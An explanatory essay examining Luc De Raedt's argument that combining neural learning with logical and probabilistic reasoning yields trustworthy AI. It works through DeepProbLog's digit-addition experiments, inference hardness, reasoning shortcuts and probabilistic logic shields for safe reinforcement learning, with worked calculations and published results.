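# Luc De Raedt's argument that integrating learning and reasoning yields trustworthy AI

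## What De Raedt argues, and where the argument comes from

Luc De Raedt is a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium and Örebro University in Sweden. He works on neurosymbolic AI, which combines two older traditions of artificial intelligence. One builds neural networks, which are models that learn from examples, by adjusting many numbers, to turn inputs (such as a photograph) into outputs (such as the word "van"). The other, symbolic AI, draws conclusions from facts, rules and constraints written by people. De Raedt argues that people can't trust a system that only learns from data, because it lacks the ability to reason, and that neural networks should therefore work together with logic. He also thinks that connecting the two requires probability.

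### From logic to neural networks

De Raedt took his doctorate at KU Leuven in 1991 and held the chair of machine learning at Freiburg from 1999 to 2006, according to *Luc De Raedt*, a profile by the Swedish research network ELLIIT. He now directs Leuven.AI, KU Leuven's institute for AI. In *Interview with Luc De Raedt*, Demers (2025) asked what first drew him to combining logic and learning. He said he belonged to a logic group but wanted to do machine learning, which had been the subject of his master's.

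Probability came later, when many researchers were trying to get computers to write programs and De Raedt grew pessimistic that their methods would ever work. Language models now do this very well, which he told Demers he had never expected to see in his lifetime. His group turned to probabilistic logics and developed ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can hold with a stated probability. The group added neural networks after discussions prompted by a visitor who was combining them with logic.

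*How to make logics neurosymbolic*, a talk by De Raedt, Marra and colleagues at the KR 2023 conference on knowledge representation, explains how ProbLog works with a toy program. A burglary happens with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either one sets off an alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5, and if she hears it she calls. The alarm goes off with probability 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28, where subtracting 0.02 avoids counting the case of a burglary during an earthquake twice. The probability that Mary calls is half of that, 0.14. The steps are ordinary logical deductions with numbers attached, and anyone can read them afterwards.

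### Learning and reasoning

The same talk opens with a question from a Belgian practice exam for learner drivers. The learner looks at a traffic scene and has to say whether the red car, the blue van or the white car can go first. Answering requires two abilities. The first is recognizing the vehicles and their positions, which is a job for a neural network because nobody can write out by hand all the rules for identifying vehicles from pixels. The second is applying the traffic rules, which are already written down, to determine who goes first.

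In *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a 2025 Cambridge handbook on the law, ethics and policy of AI, Meert, De Laet and De Raedt divide driving in the same way. Learning is used to tell whether a traffic light is in view, and reasoning to decide whether one needs to stop. They use the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of learning, under which a machine learns if its performance at a specific task improves with experience. A checkers program that Arthur Samuel began in the 1950s did this by playing many games. For reasoning they use Léon Bottou's definition, the "algebraic manipulation of previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". "Algebraic" here means little more than combining pieces of knowledge according to rules. Bottou intended the definition to cover probabilistic reasoning as well as logic, so it includes the calculation about Mary.

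One attraction of written knowledge is that it can be reused. The rules for working out who goes first can also be used to work out who must wait, and what changes if the van comes from the other side, without a new program or a new batch of photographs for each question. De Raedt often compares the division between learning and reasoning to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking. The analogy is loose (the slides put 2+2 under fast thinking), and the argument doesn't depend on how human minds work.

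### The argument, claim by claim

De Raedt makes his case in talks, abstracts and interviews over several years. It consists of separate claims, some stronger than others.

De Raedt gives the broadest version of his argument in *Meet Luc De Raedt* (February 2023), a portrait published by WASP, the Swedish research programme that recruited him to Örebro. He says that AI systems need reasoning to justify and explain their results, and learning to adapt their behaviour to experience, and that without these abilities they cannot really be called intelligent.

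Few people would dispute the remark about learning. Whether the remark about justification is right depends on what counts as a justification, and De Raedt has proof in mind. He told Demers that when a system proves something, the proof is in a sense the explanation. A program that works out that the white car goes first can list the rules it used, which a plain network cannot do. But De Raedt's own chapter with Meert and De Laet describes several other kinds of explanation for networks that do no explicit reasoning. An analyst can estimate which facts weighed most when a network refused a loan, or search for the smallest change to the application that would have got it approved. These methods often only approximate how the network behaves on cases similar to the one being explained. Because they give some explanation but no proof, "cannot justify" is easier to defend than "cannot explain".

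De Raedt concedes that proofs have a limit too, because they do not let him look deep inside the network that supplied the facts. If the network mistakes the white car for a van, the answer can be wrong even though the deduction is flawless. Meert and colleagues are not very worried about this. People do not explain how their eyes and brain turn light into a traffic light either. They say that they stopped because the light was red, which is a good explanation as long as the light was in fact red.

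De Raedt makes a more modest claim in the abstract of his keynote at IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences, in Montreal on 21 August 2025. He writes that the focus in AI is on using just data, "but one should not learn what one already knows" (IJCAI, 2025). *Neurosymbolic AI*, his abstract for the 2026 IPMU conference, repeats the sentence word for word. The handbook chapter gives a good example from tax. A country's tax rules are written down, so it makes no sense to train a model on tax declarations in the hope that it will rediscover them.

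This principle is hard to dispute where the knowledge is exact and available, but a lot of knowledge is neither. Nobody can write a separate set of spam rules for every user, and choosing a route takes learned patterns of traffic jams as well as a map. It therefore matters a great deal how much of a practical task is "already known", and the principle does not settle that. De Raedt and his co-authors listed "which knowledge to use" among the open challenges in their 2023 talk.

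De Raedt then goes a step further and wants known constraints to bind what the network learns. With constraints on the learning process, he told Demers, one knows that the model will satisfy them, and "that already gives you some trust", though he was quick to say that it is not a full explanation. This is true of some methods and not of others. A hard constraint is one that the output cannot violate; a soft constraint only makes violations costly during training. The talk by De Raedt and colleagues includes a well-known soft method, semantic loss. Suppose that a network must put a picture into exactly one of three classes, and that it gives the classes probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. Treating these as independent, the chance that exactly one label is true is

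0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.572.

Training then adds a penalty to the ordinary error. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this number, multiplied by a weight that the designer chooses. It shrinks to zero as the network becomes certain of exactly one class, so training pushes the network toward that certainty. The finished network can still break the rule on a new picture. De Raedt's assurance to Demers therefore applies to systems with hard constraints, but not to every system called neurosymbolic.

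### Why probability comes in

De Raedt adds probability as a third component alongside learning and reasoning, and his slogan is "neurosymbolic AI = neural + probabilistic + logical AI". He says he coined it, in CORDIS's *Foundations of neurosymbolic AI for learning and reasoning*, the European Union's public description of his DeepLog project. A version of it was already the title of a workshop paper he wrote with four colleagues in 2019. The idea grew out of his earlier work. Researchers had combined logic and probability for years in a field called statistical relational AI, and in *From Statistical Relational AI to Neural Symbolic Computation*, De Raedt (2022) argued that neurosymbolic AI has similar problems and can use similar solutions.

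There is also a technical reason for using probability. A network is trained by working out how a slight change in each adjustable number would change the error, then making small corrections. This requires statements to have values that can change slightly, such as a probability of 0.53, rather than being only true or false. In the abstract of a 2024 talk at the LPOP workshop on logic programming, De Raedt calls probability "necessary" for this purpose. However, he reads the word broadly and elsewhere includes fuzzy logic, in which statements hold to a degree. That makes the claim easier to defend but less specific. Most readers would accept that graded values are needed to connect the network to the rules, but it takes more argument to show that these should be probabilities in the strict sense.

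De Raedt argues that any system combining neural networks with logic should include both ordinary neural networks and ordinary logic as special cases. In his view, many existing systems fail this test because their designers build the rules into the network itself, and the result can no longer reason logically.

At the same workshop, Henry Kautz of the University of Virginia argued for a looser combination, saying that a large language model (a network trained to predict text) that uses theorem provers and planners is enough for a basic integration of the two kinds of thinking. De Raedt objected to this approach in April 2026, though he did not name Kautz. Language models already call tools and solvers, he says in WASP's *WASF 2026 explores the foundations of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), but the integration is "largely ad hoc and lacks formal guarantees of correctness or reliability". He wants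 combinations that are modular, interpretable and guaranteed to behave as intended.

The disagreement seems to be more about what anyone can guarantee about such systems than about what they can do. A sound theorem prover correctly solves the problem it receives, but the language model may have passed it the wrong one. De Raedt has a point, although his own kind of system has much the same weakness when its neural network misreads an image.

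### What "trustworthy" means

De Raedt rarely uses the word "trustworthy." In his keynote abstract, he says he wants "to reason with the resulting models in a trustworthy manner" but does not elaborate. The broader promise of "explainable, trustworthy, and safe systems" is WASP's wording, from its news item about the keynote (WASP, 2025). The handbook chapter is more useful because it starts with what can be wrong with a model that has already passed its tests.

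Developers usually grade a model on a test set, examples kept out of its training. Meert and colleagues consider this crucial but not sufficient. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose a model screens 10,000 people and makes 100 mistakes, 80 of them on a minority of 500. Its accuracy is 99%, but its error rate is 16% for the minority and about 0.2% for everyone else. The chapter's real example is facial recognition, where training data with too few people of colour led to more mistakes on those people.

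Some groups may be missing from the data. A medical model may be trained only on adults because their consent is easier to obtain. It may then not work for children, whose physiology is different, and testing it on adults will not reveal the problem. Some requirements must also hold in every case, so good average performance does not satisfy them. For example, a car that drives on the sidewalk only rarely still breaks the law.

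Trustworthy AI in this sense is AI whose results people can explain and whose behaviour they can show to meet stated requirements. Showing that it meets them is difficult. Changing a few pixels, unnoticeably to a human, can make a network read a stop sign as a speed limit, and there are too many possible images to test them all. A proof would cover every image, but Meert and colleagues acknowledge that proving that a model obeys a given constraint is in many cases "computationally intractable", meaning that the calculation would take impossibly long, and that researchers then have to settle for approximations.

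De Raedt's remedy does not help equally with all of these examples. A written rule deals directly with the sidewalk case, but it helps with the children only if someone knows how their physiology differs and writes that down too. A network that recognises some faces badly will keep doing so even with good rules, unless one of them is about fairness and the designers can enforce it.

### His own cautions

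De Raedt is more cautious than the phrase "third wave of AI", which he also uses, might suggest. He told Demers that logic, probability and neural networks are each too limited alone, and that integrating them should combine their strengths, but "you also inherit their weaknesses". One weakness is that probabilistic inference is hard to compute, and a full combination of the three cannot avoid it. His solution is to build specific systems for specific cases, which can be very efficient. That is sensible, but a little at odds with a project like DeepLog, which aims at a general framework.

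He also fears that people will take neurosymbolic AI for a universal solution and then be disappointed, since a model has to fit its task. In the Montreal keynote he predicted that the field would reach the top of its hype curve within two to five years. On the theory, he wrote in his DeepLog proposal that there was "only little understanding of the underlying principles", and in April 2026 he was still asking for formal models that define what the different approaches can and cannot achieve.

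Three pieces of work from De Raedt's own group test parts of the argument. DeepProbLog, which is trained to add handwritten digits, tests whether it helps to give a system knowledge we already have, in this case how to add, instead of making it learn this from data. The work on shields, which are layers of rules about danger that change a learning agent's choice of action, tests how strictly known constraints can limit behaviour. The experiment on large language models tests the premise of the whole argument, that learning from data alone does not make a system able to reason.

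## DeepProbLog: adding handwritten digits with a neural network and logical rules

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog by letting neural networks supply some of the probabilities. In its standard test, the program receives pictures of two handwritten digits, say a 3 and a 5, and should answer with their sum, 8. The training data consist of thousands of such pairs, each labelled with the correct sum but not with the individual digits. The pictures come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that has long been a standard test for neural networks.

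Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, compared the program with a plain neural network that looks at both pictures and picks one of the 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18. The plain network has to learn addition from the examples while also learning to read digits. DeepProbLog starts with the rule for addition, so it only has to learn to read digits.

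### The recipe, step by step

In their 2023 talk, De Raedt and colleagues gave a seven-step recipe for making a logic neurosymbolic, and the digit program follows it. Someone first writes down the rule:

`addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.`

The sign `:-` means "if". Pictures A and B add up to Sum if A shows the digit M, B shows the digit N, and Sum is M + N.

The designers then connect a neural network to `digit`, which makes `digit` a neural predicate. DeepProbLog treats the network's ten outputs as the probabilities of ten facts. For one ambiguous picture in the talk, the network gives a probability of 0.53 to "this is a 7", 0.35 to "this is a 1" and small amounts to other digits. ProbLog needs no changes because it already works with facts that have probabilities.

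Next, the program looks for proofs. Suppose the label on a pair is 1. Only two proofs are possible, one where the first picture is a 0 and the second a 1, and one where the first is a 1 and the second a 0. The program ignores the digits from 2 to 9, since they can't be part of a sum of 1. In the talk's example, the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second picture, the probabilities are 0.2 for a 0 and 0.6 for a 1.

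The program now turns logic into arithmetic. "And" becomes multiplication and "or" becomes addition, so the probability that the sum is 1 is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.48 + 0.02 = 0.50.

The last step is to differentiate, which means calculating how this 0.50 would change if the network's outputs changed slightly. Raising the probability that the first picture is a 0 by 0.01 would add 0.006, because the second picture is a 1 with probability 0.6. Raising the probability that the first picture is a 1 by the same amount would add only 0.002. Training adjusts the network to bring the probability of the correct sum as close to 1 as possible. Because the network's ten outputs for a picture always total 1, the first picture's probability of being a 0 rises and its probabilities of being other digits fall, including the probability of being a 1.

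The network can learn without digit labels because the rule and the known sum together produce a provisional label for each picture, which ordinary network training can then use. Once we know that the sum is 1, the probability that the first picture is a 0 is 0.48 / 0.50 = 0.96. The correction therefore pushes the network's 0.8 for a 0 up towards 0.96, and its 0.1 for a 1 down towards 0.04. Some sums determine both digits with certainty, since 0 can only be 0 + 0 and 18 can only be 9 + 9.

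### Keeping logic and networks intact

De Raedt's test for any combination of logic and neural networks is that pure logic and pure neural networks should remain special cases of it. DeepProbLog does well on this test because it keeps the rule and the network separate. Removing the neural predicate leaves ordinary ProbLog, which becomes an ordinary logic program if every probability is 0 or 1. Keeping the neural predicate and removing the rules leaves a digit classifier.

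DeepProbLog may preserve probability slightly less fully than logic and neural networks. *From statistical relational to neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2024), a survey De Raedt co-wrote, grades 22 systems on how fully they keep each of the three, using capital letters for the higher grade. DeepProbLog gets capitals for logic and neural networks but a small letter for probability. None of the 22 systems gets all three capitals.

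The separation also makes the digit reader reusable. Manhaeve and colleagues put the reader they had trained on one-digit sums into a program for adding two-digit numbers, with a slightly longer rule and no further training. The program got 93.36% of the sums right, close to the 95.16% achieved with a reader trained on two-digit sums. The plain network cannot be reused like this, because its only outputs are the sums from 0 to 18.

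### How much the rule helps

The 2019 experiments give these accuracies on pairs that the systems had not seen in training:

| Numbers to add | Training pairs | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One digit | 30,000 | 93.46% | 97.20% |
| One digit | 3,000 | 78.32% | 92.18% |
| One digit | 300 | 23.64% | 67.19% |
| Two digits | 15,000 | 60.85% | 95.16% |
| Two digits | 1,500 | 1.34% | 87.21% |
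| Two digits | 150 | 0.80% | 72.73% |
| One digit, 60% of labels random | 30,000 | 52.67% | 92.90% |

The rule helps only a little when there is plenty of clean data, but far more when examples are scarce, because the plain network has to handle 100 combinations of digits and DeepProbLog's network only ten digits. With 300 pairs, DeepProbLog is better than the plain network but not dependable, since the 67.19% is an average over runs that differed a lot (the standard deviation was 25 points).

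The last row comes from a test in which the researchers replaced a share of the training labels with random numbers from 0 to 18. They also tried adding a rule that some labels are random, which describes the data rather than the task, and let the program estimate the share. When the true share was 60%, it estimated 61.8%. With 80% random labels, the rule raised DeepProbLog's accuracy from 46.42% to 73.22%.

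Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer software in *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine*. On one-digit numbers, the plain network reached 97.46% accuracy, against 97.90% with the rule. The gap had shrunk from almost four points to less than half a point, perhaps because the two papers trained their networks differently. On longer numbers the rule still helped greatly, raising accuracy from 79.36% to 95.64% with two digits and from 0.00% to 91.76% with four. Using the rule only as a soft constraint, through a penalty during training, reached only 0.04% with four digits.

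So the headline comparison of 97.20% with 93.46% is by now weak evidence. The results on longer numbers and small training sets are much better evidence, and they support De Raedt's principle that one should not learn what one already knows, at least in the favourable case where the rule is exact and complete. The researchers gave one system the correct rule and made the other discover it. This is a fair test of the principle, but it gives little evidence about tasks where people know only part of the rule or have it slightly wrong. A team with labelled digits could also train a digit reader and pass its output to a calculator, so DeepProbLog is useful when those labels are missing and only the final results are available.

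The group has also worked on reading handwritten tax forms. CORDIS's *Deep Probabilistic Logics*, a list of publications from De Raedt's DeepLog grant, includes a 2025 paper on the task.

A network trained with a correct rule can still learn the wrong digits. In a variant of the task, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the program three pictures, the third showing the sum of the first two, and no other labels. The network soon learned to call every picture a 0, since 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. This is a reasoning shortcut, where a system satisfies its rules with the wrong concepts. The researchers fixed it by penalizing the network for giving the same answer all the time. The network still failed at a penalty weight of 2, sometimes learned the digits at 4, and always learned them at 8.

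A similar test used pictures of two coins, labelled only "same" or "different". Two networks had to work out which side of each coin was up. In 100 runs without further labels, only 11% ended with the intended meanings of heads and tails. Another 33% found a different solution that fitted the labels equally well, for example with heads and tails swapped, and the rest failed. Adding ten examples with a heads-or-tails label for one of the coins raised the success rate from 11% to 92%. Evidently, a few direct labels can specify the intended meanings of the network's symbols, which the rule cannot.

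### What a proof explains

DeepProbLog offers a good test of De Raedt's view that a proof is, in a sense, an explanation. Suppose the ambiguous picture from the talk comes first and a clear 4 comes second. The program's most likely answer is 11, and its proof is that the first picture shows a 7, the second shows a 4, and 7 + 4 = 11. If the writer meant a 1, the answer is wrong, but anyone who reads the proof can see that the addition is correct and that the mistake was in reading the first picture. The plain network would give the same answer without a proof to check.

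The proof doesn't explain why the network gave 7 a higher probability than 1. De Raedt concedes this limit, but he told Demers that a logical explanation still gives people higher-level concepts to work with, such as the most likely proof. In the example with the sum of 1, the most likely proof is 0 + 1, which accounts for 0.48 of the total probability of 0.50. It therefore summarizes the program's reasoning well, though it would do so less well if many proofs had similar probabilities.

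None of the nine experiments in the DeepProbLog paper tests whether such explanations make people trust a system for good reasons. This omission seems to be common in the field. In *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024) systematically reviewed papers from leading conferences in 2021 and 2022, looking for work on privacy, fairness, safety and interpretability (roughly, how well users can understand what a system does). All but two of the papers they found were about interpretability. They also note that researchers generally assess the interpretability of their own systems.

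The review cites studies that give reason for caution about AI explanations in general. Explanations can help novices work with an AI system without helping experts. In one study, people and AI working together decided faster but less accurately when the AI gave explanations. Even explanations that are not particularly useful can lead people to rely too much on a system. A proof has an advantage over many explanations because it is the actual calculation, not an account made up afterwards. But a reader may take a tidy derivation as a sign that the neural network also read the digits correctly.

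### What exact inference costs

The drawback of this approach is the computing time it takes. As with Mary's alarm, the program can't just add the probabilities of proofs that may hold at the same time. If a burglary has a probability of 0.1 and an earthquake 0.05, the chance of an alarm is 0.145, not 0.15.

With two independent causes, the correction is easy. In larger programs, proofs often share facts, and correcting for every possible overlap among just twenty proofs can take more than a million terms. ProbLog therefore rewrites the formula first, a step called knowledge compilation. "A burglary or an earthquake" becomes "a burglary, or no burglary but an earthquake". These alternatives can't both be true, so the program can add their probabilities to get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. Finding such a form for a large formula can take a lot of computation, but the program can reuse the result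 each time the network's probabilities change.

Derkinderen and colleagues point out that digit addition avoids this problem. A picture can't be both a 0 and a 1, so the proofs never overlap. There can still be a great many proofs, since two four-digit numbers can add up to 9,999 in ten thousand ways.

The most thorough study of the problem comes from De Raedt's own group. In *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024) proved that it is #P-complete to compute the exact gradients, the numbers used to adjust the network during training. Roughly, this means that it is as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true, and no known method does that quickly in every case. Even approximating the gradients with a guaranteed limit on the error is NP-hard, so a fast method for that is very unlikely to exist either.

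One approximation that takes little compute is to draw random digits according to the network's probabilities and see how often they give the right sum. An untrained network adding four-digit numbers almost never gets the right sum this way, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Its guesses improve as it becomes confident, and after about 700 training steps the approximate gradients closely matched the exact ones. But the researchers had used exact inference to get through those 700 steps. They also proved that in the worst case, the share of facts the network can have wrong for the approximation to still work shrinks as the problem grows, so training on a large problem may never reach the stage where it works.

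Maene and colleagues then tested the fast approximations people use in practice on 33 formulas from a model-counting competition. Exact solvers could handle these formulas easily, but none of the fast methods could optimise them consistently. The researchers warn that the result may not carry over to every neurosymbolic task, and digit addition is easier. In the 2025 experiments, a fuzzy method that treats the proofs as independent scored 91.72% on four-digit numbers, practically the same as exact probability. WeightME, the estimator Maene and colleagues developed, gave more accurate gradients than the fast methods, but it relies on a solver for an NP-hard problem.

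De Raedt proposes to reduce the computation required through specialised systems and better engineering. He told Demers that neural networks became popular only after people had put a lot of work into running them on graphics processors (GPUs) and into tools such as TensorFlow.

Derkinderen and colleagues also tested a specialised version of the addition rule, taken from earlier papers, in which the program adds column by column and carries, as children learn to do at school. With this version the system could add ten-digit numbers with 85% accuracy, which requires reading twenty pictures correctly. The time per batch rose only from 5.15 milliseconds for one-digit numbers to 6.06 for ten-digit ones. They caution that this kind of simplification is not possible in general. Someone has to notice the problem's repeating structure and write a rule that exploits it.

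DeepLog, the general framework for which De Raedt has an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council, is meant to handle the engineering. His proposal on CORDIS promised open-source software, which Manhaeve, Colamonaco and colleagues (2026) published in *DeepLog*. The code works inside PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, and runs the logical part on a GPU along with the network.

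For one-digit addition, DeepLog is roughly 11,000 times faster than the original DeepProbLog, taking about 0.6 microseconds per question instead of about 6 milliseconds. Some of that gain comes from the hardware and from handling thousands of questions at once, but DeepLog is more than 500 times faster even without a GPU. The times exclude compilation. Better engineering has made each step much faster, but when the program uses the original rule, the number of steps still grows as steeply with the length of the numbers as it did before. Four-digit addition takes DeepLog 54 milliseconds per question on a GPU, almost 100,000 times as long as one-digit addition.

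The group still treats scaling as an open problem. CORDIS's *Beyond the black box* describes a fellowship under Giuseppe Marra and De Raedt. The fellowship proposal describes the amount of computation this kind of inference needs as an obstacle to practical use, and plans to search through the possibilities step by step and stop early, with a guaranteed limit on the error. *DPNL* (2026), a paper from October, presents a new inference method for many kinds of symbolic program, and its experiments show that the method can substantially extend the range of feasible problems. The hardness proofs still hold for the worst cases, so how well such methods scale will depend on how much structure real problems have.

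## A safety shield for a learning agent: what a guarantee covers

De Raedt told Demers that constraints on learning give some trust because one knows the system will satisfy them. His group's work on shields is a good test of this remark because its constraints, such as not crashing, matter. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Learning to drive this way is dangerous, so a shield checks the agent's choices against written rules before the agent acts.

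Early shields blocked any action that broke the rules. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues wrote in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) that the main downside is that someone must supply at least a rough model of which actions are unsafe and when. These shields also treated every action as either safe or unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Yang, Marra and colleagues instead gave each action a probability of being safe. The paper, which De Raedt co-authored, won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI, according to AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023).

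### Reweighting the agent's choices

The 2023 slides by De Raedt and colleagues use the example of a car that can accelerate, go left or go right to explain the shield. Its sensors estimate the probability of an obstacle at 0.8 in front, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. One ProbLog rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle, and two others give 0.4 if it turns towards one.

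| Action | Agent's probability | Probability of staying safe | Probability after shielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Left | 0.30 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.92 | 0.48 |
| Right | 0.20 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.80 | 0.28 |

Without a shield, the car stays safe with probability 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.576. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its safety and divides by 0.576, so that the results add up to 1 again. The new safety is

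0.24 × 0.28 + 0.48 × 0.92 + 0.28 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73.

The shield lowers the risk of a crash from 42% to 27%. Always going left would lower it to 8%, but the shield keeps part of the agent's preference for accelerating. In the version on AIhub, the car can also brake or do nothing, and both are perfectly safe under the rules. The same calculation still gives a 24% chance of accelerating and an overall safety of only about 0.76.

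One reason to leave a dangerous action available is that a shield that blocks it can spoil the learning, because the agent updates its policy (its probabilities for the actions) as if the shield were not there. With reweighting, the agent learns through the shield and gets information about the safety of every action, including those it did not take. Yang and colleagues also add a training penalty, the negative logarithm of the shielded policy's safety, which is about 0.31 in the example. Their system therefore also contains a soft constraint, and needs it. With perfect sensors, the combination led to 10.8% fewer violations than reweighting alone and 24.7% fewer than the penalty alone.

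### What the shield guarantees, and how it did in tests

Yang and colleagues proved that the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one in every situation. The shielded policy's safety is the average of the squared safeties divided by the average safety under the original policy. This is at least the original average because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The result only compares the two policies, so it doesn't guarantee any minimum level of safety. If every available action had a safety of 0.1, the shield would change nothing.

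Their second result is that learning converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in all situations, but neither result guarantees that the agent won't crash.

They tested the shield in three simple games, each in two versions. In Stars the agent collects stars while avoiding a stationary fire, in Pacman it must avoid moving ghosts, and in Car Racing the car must stay off the grass. They compared the shield with PPO, a standard learning method without a shield, and with VSRL, which uses a blocking shield. They trained each agent five times, for 600,000 steps each time. The table gives the violations during training with perfect sensors, on a scale from 0 to 1 that differs from game to game.

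| Game | No shield | Blocking shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stars, unpredictable moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as 50.2% fewer violations than without a shield and 25.7% fewer than with the blocking shield, at a similar score. Averaging the columns gives larger reductions, 57% and 41%. With noisy sensors, they report 51.3% fewer violations than without a shield, 24.5% fewer than with the blocking shield, and 13.5% fewer than with a variant of the blocking shield that occasionally lets any action through.

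The shield is clearly useful, but it eliminates violations only in the first row, where the fire doesn't move and the agent always moves as intended, so four sensors and one rule cover every danger. In Pacman with one ghost, 0.65 corresponds to roughly 4,500 violations, compared with 6,400 without a shield. In Car Racing, the stricter shield did worse than no shield. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, and an agent that relies on them completely can't learn to allow for speed.

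### Looking further ahead

One weakness of the shield is that it usually checks only the next step. In Pacman, looking two steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.65, and a third step cut them to 0.57. But the time needed to evaluate the program rose steeply, from 0.01 seconds for one step to 27 seconds for four, and the researchers report no game results for four steps.

Later work applied the shield to harder settings. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied it with several agents learning at once. Debot, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, used it in MiniHack, a game with lava and monsters, and wrote of "strong guarantees with respect to logical constraints". On its project page, *NeSy MiniHack*, the group claims more modestly that the agent dies significantly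 less during training than one without a shield.

The most substantial improvement came in November 2026, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), including De Raedt, shield whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection. Small risks add up over a manoeuvre: ten steps that are each 98% safe are together about 82% safe. Calculating a manoeuvre's safety exactly would require a model of how the environment responds to each action. The agent doesn't have one, so a neural network learns to estimate that safety from experience.

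In one of their two simulated towns, the car repeats its previous move with probability 0.3, to imitate inertia. Agents with the new shield committed 98% fewer violations there than agents with the 2023 version if the safety network had trained beforehand, and 75% fewer if it learned along the way. In the larger town, agents with the 2023 shield never learned to reach the goal. These large gains rest on the safety network's estimate. Ascari and colleagues proved that the correct safety value exists and is unique for manoeuvres of limited length, but this does not guarantee that their network has found it.

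### Hard constraints and soft penalties

We can test De Raedt's remark on the earlier rule that exactly one of three labels is true. Suppose a network gives the labels independent probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The rule then holds with probability 0.504 + 0.054 + 0.024 = 0.582, with one term for each permitted combination. Semantic loss turns this into a training penalty of −ln 0.582 ≈ 0.54, which has no effect once training is over. If the finished network gives a new picture 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the program accepts every label above 0.5, it will accept two labels and break the rule.

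Under a hard constraint, the program keeps only the three permitted combinations and divides their probabilities by 0.582. The first label now has a probability of 0.87, the second 0.09 and the third 0.04. The rule holds whichever label the program picks.

The shield does the same calculation, keeping the safe cases and rescaling them. The result is weaker because the program controls its labels completely, whereas conditioning on safety changes the car's action but not whether there is an obstacle.

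Even with hard constraints, De Raedt's remark holds without qualification only for what a system outputs, not for what happens next in the world, which is what people usually have in mind when they ask whether a car is safe. He told Demers only that a model "will obey certain regularities", which is consistent with this limit.

### Wrong rules and misread sensors

The proof that the shield never makes things worse applies only to safety as calculated from the shield's own rules and sensor readings. In the conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues write that the relation between this safety model and the real environment needs further investigation. The shield can reduce true safety when the sensor is wrong. Suppose there is certainly an obstacle in front of the car, but the sensor gives it a probability of only 0.1. The shield then rates accelerating as 91% safe and raises the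 probability of accelerating from 0.50 to 0.51. As a result, the car's true safety falls slightly, from 0.486 without the shield to 0.480 with it.

The probabilistic shield can take a 40% chance of fire into account, while a blocking shield has to round it down to no fire. Probabilities don't help, though, when a sensor gives a wrong reading with high confidence. The noisy sensors in the 2023 tests were more than 99% accurate, which is an optimistic assumption for a camera on a real street.

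Rules can also be wrong in subtle ways. Ascari and colleagues assume correct rules and noise-free sensors, and their program defines stopping as always safe. But in the town with inertia, a car that chooses to stop in front of a pedestrian may repeat its last move and drive on. The rule is correct only if it refers to the action the car performs, rather than the one it chooses. This helps explain why shielding single actions did so much worse there.

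### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Even correct rules and a perfect record in training do not make a system safe if its network has learned the wrong concepts, as when DeepProbLog's network called every picture a 0. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example of this problem, called a reasoning shortcut. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and the training labels record only "stop" or "go". A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still gets every answer right. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and drive on.

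More data of the same kind would not help. Marconato and colleagues proved a formula for counting the ways a network can misread the concepts and still give perfect answers. A simplified version with only two concepts, pedestrian and red light, has four situations. The network must recognise the situation with neither, because that is the only one where the car may go. It can read each of the other three as any of those three, since they all mean "stop". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the road that give perfect answers, of which one is correct.

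The paper compares several remedies, and the same method of counting shows how much each would help in this small example:

| Remedy | Perfect solutions left |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| Label both concepts in scenes with a pedestrian and no red light | 9 |
| Make the network keep different situations distinct (reconstruction) | 6 |
| Train on the ambulance's emergency rule as well | 4 |
| Make the network read each concept separately | 1 |

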